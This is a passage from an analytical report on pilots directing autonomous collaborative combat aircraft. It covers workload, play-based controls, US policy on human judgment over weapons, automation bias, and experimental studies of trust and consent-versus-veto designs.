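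The two claims don't directly conflict. Kunkel was describing the number of aircraft that pilots had used effectively in tests, and Cropsey was describing how much information might reach them once the whole network was running. A pilot might easily send eight CCAs on patrol and still be unable to absorb the data from eight sets of sensors. ATACM gives Cropsey's concern some support, because incoming radio calls pushed the modeled pilot past the limit.

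Cropsey's and Kunkel's claims are harder to reconcile as advice about how many CCAs to give each pilot. If Cropsey is right, Kunkel's larger ratios may hold only for the amount of data pilots received in those tests. Kunkel disclosed neither the ratios nor any workload scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the pilots were to their limits. Under the fan-out formula, simpler autonomy should also lower the number of aircraft a pilot can direct, because each one needs help sooner. Kunkel could still be right if the displays were very good or the CCAs' tasks required few decisions.

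On the day Kunkel spoke, Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, said the jet could already control up to eight autonomous drones. The jet's ability to send orders to eight drones doesn't establish that a pilot can supervise that many in a fight.

### From single orders to plays

F-22 pilots have directed uncrewed aircraft from tablets, using orders that leave different amounts of work to the software. A waypoint only sets where the aircraft goes, while an order to patrol leaves the route to the software and an order to engage leaves it the maneuvers.

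A **play** goes further, much as in American football, where one call tells several players what to do. The operator states an intent, and the software chooses the vehicles and plans their movements. AFRL led the development of a ground control station that works this way, called IMPACT, in which one person directs air, ground and sea vehicles defending a military base. A typical play runs as follows:

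1. The operator picks a type of play, such as air surveillance, and a location, such as a building.
2. The software recommends a vehicle, taking account of fuel, weather and how soon each one could arrive. It then plans the quickest route around any no-fly zones.
3. The operator checks the plan, changes it if necessary and confirms it.
4. The vehicle carries out the play. As Lyons and colleagues describe, the operator can change any part of it at any time, and the software reassigns vehicles where necessary to keep to the operator's intent.

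IMPACT can also respond automatically to events the operator has agreed on in advance, which saves time but removes the check in the third step.

Plays could raise the fan-out because one order can cover several aircraft. If a pilot spends 12 seconds on a play that sends out three CCAs, the order takes four seconds per aircraft. The time needed to check each aircraft may not fall in the same way, since the pilot might still have to look at all three. When the software recommends the play, the pilot also has to judge the recommendation, the kind of decision that CAE's researchers studied.

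AFRL tested IMPACT with eight people who had relevant military experience, most of them as drone pilots. Each directed 12 simulated vehicles in hour-long missions. They did better on several measures of mission performance with IMPACT than with a control station that had no plays. However, a separate sensor operator interpreted the vehicles' video for them, so they had less information to handle than a fighter pilot might.

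The test also revealed problems with touch and voice controls that matter for cockpit design. The operators could call plays by mouse, touch or voice, but of 388 plays they called only three by voice and none by touch. Some found the touchscreens imprecise, and the speech software got about 23 percent of words wrong even when people used commands it was designed to recognize. Two operators called plays by voice but neglected to confirm them promptly, so those plays took an average of 14 minutes to complete.

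Pilots can't use a mouse in a fighter. A small tablet may work better than the IMPACT touchscreens, which were large desktop monitors that people had to reach for, but the pilot will be using it in a maneuvering jet, perhaps with gloves on. Forgetting a confirmation would also matter more in the air, because the pilot could believe that a CCA was guarding one side while it was still waiting for approval.

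### What the flights have shown

Fighter pilots have used controls of this kind in flight, though with few aircraft at a time. In the 2025 exercise with XQ-58As, held at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida according to EX2's *USAF demonstrates MUM-T with F-15 and F-16 and Kratos XQ-58A*, each pilot directed two. One of them flew an F-15E, where an officer in the second seat can share the work. The F-22 has only one seat, and its pilots directed a single aircraft each time: in the company-funded demonstration of October 2025, in the February 2026 test and in the Air Force's own first flight with a real CCA that October.

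Even two is far fewer than the eight Taiclet mentioned. A successful flight is also poor evidence about workload, because a pilot can complete a test while working at their limit or neglecting something the test didn't require, such as watching for other threats.

The Air Force could measure the workload by having the same pilots fly the same mission with no CCAs, then with one, two and four, with realistic radio traffic each time. It could compare their NASA-TLX ratings and how well they flew and fought in their own jets. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

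## Human judgment over the use of weapons

When a CCA carries weapons, a pilot who trusts it when they shouldn't can cause the death of someone nobody meant to attack. US policy addresses that risk by requiring human judgment over the use of force, but it does not specify how much judgment the pilot must exercise or when.

### What US policy requires

The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build systems that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Displays must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets.

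The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

A CCA could be a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on its software and its orders. It is semi-autonomous if the pilot picks out a particular flight of bombers and the CCA decides when to fire at them. If the pilot sends it to attack any bomber of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific group. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) classes aircraft like the CCA as autonomous weapons supervised by a human, which is right only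 if they can choose targets themselves.

The distinction matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that hit equipment to protect a crewed platform from a sudden attack. A CCA that chose its own targets when shooting down missiles heading for its pilot's F-22 would apparently not need a senior review.

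The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023).

It is unclear whether the 2023 version is still in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) to issue an update within 90 days, by early September. As of December 6, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable," meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. That could be a weaker standard, since recalling a CCA after it had hit the wrong target would also be corrective action. Congress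 may also set its own rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

### Judgment, control and approval

The Pentagon has never formally defined an "appropriate" level of judgment. In 2016, US diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon is used (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). That is a fair reason not to set one rule for every weapon, but the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a particular CCA doesn't meet the standard. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch argued that the directive could make autonomous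 weapons easier to develop when it ought to control them.

Many critics prefer the phrase "meaningful human control." Tan considers it just as ambiguous, but people who use it usually ask for more than the directive does. Enemark considers control meaningful only if a human takes part in selecting and engaging targets and has a chance to override the machine in time to prevent wrongful harm. The human must also be in a position to bear moral responsibility for the result.

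Approving every shot is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet both of these standards. Suppose a pilot studies a flight of four bombers, confirms that they are hostile and orders a CCA to attack them, and the CCA chooses when to fire each of its four missiles. The pilot has exercised judgment without approving any individual shot, and has kept control if they could have called off the attack. A pilot who gets four separate prompts and taps "approve" on each without looking has not exercised judgment, despite approving every shot.

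The Air Force's July 2026 missile test with the YFQ-44A made the issue of human judgment over weapons more pressing. Even if a human authorizes the release, such a test is weak evidence that a pilot in a fight could recognize a wrong target and refuse to attack it, because planners on a test range know the target in advance and can wait until everyone is ready.

### Why a pilot's approval might not be enough

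The worry about CCAs can be put as a short argument:

1. A pilot's approval is an act of judgment only if the pilot has relevant information, has time to use it and is ready to refuse.
2. Directing several CCAs at combat speed can deprive a pilot of all of these.
3. A pilot may therefore approve an attack without exercising judgment over it.

Pilots already fire at targets they know only from a radar display. They don't check how the radar processes its signals, yet few people would say that they exercise no judgment. They have good grounds for relying on the radar because they have spent years seeing where it works and where it doesn't. Pilots could also come to have good grounds for relying on a CCA's target identification, if their trust in it is well calibrated.

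Readiness to refuse may be the hardest condition to meet, because of **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Laziness can cause it, but so can a situation too fast or confusing to follow, where people may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine. Enemark thinks this probably explains some incidents in which operators of the Patriot air defense system failed to override it when it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies. Those operators were on the ground, while a CCA pilot would also have an aircraft to fly. The pilot might get a list of targets from several aircraft while under attack, and fail to notice that the software had tagged an airliner as a threat.

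Supporters of CCAs can reply that better displays would free the pilot's attention for important decisions. Cropsey's call to make targeting largely intuitive reflects this hope. The argument is plausible for tasks such as checking which CCA has missiles left. But a display that makes it effortless to approve an attack may also lead the pilot to approve it without thinking.

The directive covers the judgment of commanders as well as operators, and commanders make many of the important decisions before takeoff. They can limit where a CCA may attack, for how long and what kinds of target it may engage, and they can set these limits while not under fire. The pilot then decides whether to approve an attack within them.

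Commanders who make decisions during planning have to rely on a forecast. They can't know whether a civilian aircraft will stray into the area or the enemy will use a new decoy. The more a CCA's use depends on those decisions, the more it matters that someone can notice when the situation differs from what the planners expected.

### When the advice to strike is wrong

In the most relevant published experiment, Scielzo and Lin of CAE tested how people respond when a CCA display gives bad advice about what to attack. They put 28 people in an F-16 simulator, 14 of them pilots with military experience and 14 with little or no flying experience. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defenses, directing four CCAs from a tablet.

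Every mission had five radar tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. For each track, the tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a score from 0 to 100 percent, indicating confidence that the track was a real target. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80 percent was advice to strike. Participants could check the score against data from individual CCAs, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

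The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice across four missions. By their account of the results, the advice was good throughout one mission and bad throughout another. In a third it was good for three tracks and then bad for two, and in the fourth it was bad for three and then good for two. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet during each mission, and a blinking prompt reminded them if they hadn't done so for 45 seconds.

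Trust averaged 3.82 in the missions where the advice was good or began well, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad or began badly. In those two missions, participants also followed the advice less often and identified fewer tracks correctly.

The fall in compliance is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, because participants refused some of the bad advice. But they had help, as the pilots in the pull-down study did, because they promptly received reports when the tablet's advice had been wrong. Each report came after the decision, which would be too late to stop a missile fired on the first wrong recommendation. The drop in correct identifications also suggests that participants couldn't fully make up for bad advice by checking the data themselves.

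Scielzo and Lin concluded that the accuracy of the first few recommendations anchored trust, which then did not change significantly when accuracy changed. If so, a pilot could keep trusting a CCA that performed well early in a mission even after unfamiliar jamming had made it unreliable. The evidence for anchoring is suggestive at best. The mission that began well also had more good advice overall, three recommendations out of five against two, so trust should have been higher there even if participants had weighed all five equally. Trust in that mission did not differ significantly from trust in the mission with good advice throughout, which fits anchoring, but a sample this small could miss a real difference.

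The paper has other weaknesses:

- **Trust and performance.** Scielzo and Lin's discussion links both of their trust measures to performance. In their results, only a questionnaire given after each mission had a significant correlation with it (0.41 with correct identification and 0.48 with compliance). The ratings made during the mission did not. By the time participants filled in the questionnaire, they knew how well they had done, which may have influenced their answers.
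- **Repeated missions.** A comparison of two conditions flown by the same 28 people would normally have 27 degrees of freedom for error, a count of the independent information behind the estimate. The paper reports 84, which suggests that the researchers treated several missions by one person as if different people had flown them. That makes the results look more certain than they are. The gap in trust is large enough that it would probably survive a better analysis.
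- **The order of good and bad advice.** The design table doesn't match the results section. In the table, the advice is bad throughout the mission that the results describe as beginning with three good recommendations. The trust ratings make more sense under the description in the results.

The researchers also tried to raise workload by having fishing boats turn hostile, so that participants had to fly around them. They found a link between workload and performance in only one mission, and suspected that the boats weren't demanding enough. In that mission, participants who reported higher workload followed the advice less. One would expect the opposite if overloaded people simply accept whatever the machine recommends, but refusing and checking advice may itself have raised the workload they reported.

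CAE funded the study, and both researchers work for the company. They recommend the trust scale that an earlier CAE study validated. The main results also pool pilots with novices, so they don't show how fighter pilots in particular respond to bad advice.

### Asking for consent or allowing a veto

A designer could make a CCA wait for the pilot's consent, or let it proceed unless the pilot objects. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), which has an AFRL co-author, compared versions of these arrangements. The 41 participants, most with little or no experience with drones, watched four simulated drones search for soldiers in five-minute missions. The task was to mark each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a safe route for a convoy.

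Participants worked under four conditions. In the manual condition, they classified every soldier themselves. In the advice condition, the drone suggested an answer, but the participant still had to enter one. In the consent condition, the drone filled in an answer and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone submitted its answer, and the participant could go back and correct it.

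| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Wrong routes chosen, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

Consent and veto both led to better identification and lower workload than the other two conditions, and did not differ significantly from each other. If that held in a cockpit, letting pilots veto actions instead of requiring their approval would save them very little effort. However, the participants weren't also flying a fighter, and doing so could make each approval more demanding.

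In each mission where the drones classified targets, they mislabeled two. Participants left the most mislabels uncorrected in the veto condition, which Rebensky and colleagues attribute to complacency and automation bias. They report no significance test for this difference. They also excluded six people whose trust ratings or behavior were far from the average. Excluding outliers is common, but these may be the participants who matter most in a study of overtrust.

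The study's veto also left more room for error than a veto over weapons would. Participants could correct a label after the drone had filed it, but a pilot would have to stop an attack before the CCA fired and could not correct a missed error afterward.

Rebensky and colleagues suggest that consent may suit reconnaissance, while advice may be better for missile strikes because it leaves the classification to the human. But in their data, advice hardly reduced workload compared with doing the job manually, so a busy pilot may have little time for the judgment it requires.

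### AFRL's study of the order to attack

AFRL has run an experiment on the moment when a pilot orders an uncrewed aircraft to attack. *Evaluating Pilots’ Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025), an article in a laboratory newsletter, describes the design. Pilots in a virtual cockpit oversaw four uncrewed aircraft and had to destroy three ground vehicles with their own cannon before enemy fighters arrived. For each missile site in the way, the pilot used a touchscreen to choose which aircraft to send against it.

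Each pilot flew two 45-minute missions. In one, the four aircraft started identical and grew different as they used fuel and weapons. In the other, they differed from the start. The researchers logged the pilots' interactions, recorded their brain activity and asked them afterward about their workload and how they made decisions.

Myers reported no results, and none appear to be public. The results could show how long such an order takes and how much the pilot looks at before giving it. But the experiment, like the strike task in the pull-down study, concerns which aircraft should attack once the decision to attack the target has been made. To study human judgment over the use of force, AFRL would need to include some targets that the pilot should refuse to attack.

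### A target approved in seconds

Suppose a CCA reports an enemy missile radar and recommends attacking it. The pilot looks at the tablet for four seconds while turning to avoid another threat, then approves the attack.

Four seconds is too short to examine the sensor data, so whether the pilot exercised judgment depends on what they knew beforehand. Suppose the software recommends attacking 90 percent of real radars and, wrongly, 10 percent of decoys. If half the signals in an area come from decoys, 90 percent of its recommendations are correct. If 90 percent of the signals come from decoys, only half of its recommendations are correct. The software distinguishes radars from decoys equally well in both areas, but a pilot who quickly approved its recommendations in the second would be wrong half the time.

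Planners can estimate the proportion of decoys before the mission and decide how high a score the software must assign before recommending an attack. If they do both and the pilot knows the limits of their estimate, a quick approval can be a reasonable exercise of judgment that began hours earlier. But if the enemy has set out far more decoys than the planners expected, the approval rests on a false assumption that the pilot had no time to discover.

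The directive sets no minimum time for such a decision. The pilot's approval would probably satisfy the directive if the display, training and tactics had been tested in realistic conditions. Under Enemark's standard, the pilot would also need a real opportunity to stop the attack if something looked wrong. In either area, the approval would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every shot, regardless of what the pilot knew about the decoys.

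### A data link lost after approval

Now suppose the pilot has plenty of time. They identify a flight of four enemy bombers, check the identification against other sensors and order a CCA to attack. A minute later, jamming cuts the link while the CCA is still on its way.

A nearby pilot has an advantage over an operator on another continent because a short link is harder to jam. But a pilot who loses the link can no longer correct the CCA or call it back.

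The directive has no specific rule for a lost link. It does require a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A CCA without a link can't get that input, so it may continue only while the attack stays within those limits. A semi-autonomous CCA also can't switch from the bombers to a target that the pilot never selected.

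Applying this is harder if the bombers split up. Tan describes a similar case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If the CCA has tracked each bomber without a break since the pilot's order, it is still pursuing the targets the pilot chose. If it lost them and then found two aircraft of the same model, those might not be from the original flight, and attacking them would come close to choosing new targets.

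A strict reading of meaningful human control would require the CCA to abandon its attack as soon as the link failed, since nobody could override it in time. That reading would also seem to rule out ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, which pilots can't recall either. The difference is one of degree, because a CCA might continue for many minutes over a much larger area, leaving more time for circumstances to change than during a missile's flight.

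Commanders could make a pilot's approval of an attack expire. A CCA might need fresh confirmation if it hadn't fired within two minutes, if its target had left a set area, or if its sensors had lost the target. A shorter time limit leaves less time for the situation to change after the pilot approves the attack. But an enemy could then stop attacks by jamming the link between pilot and aircraft, and pilots would have to keep renewing approvals for several aircraft at once.
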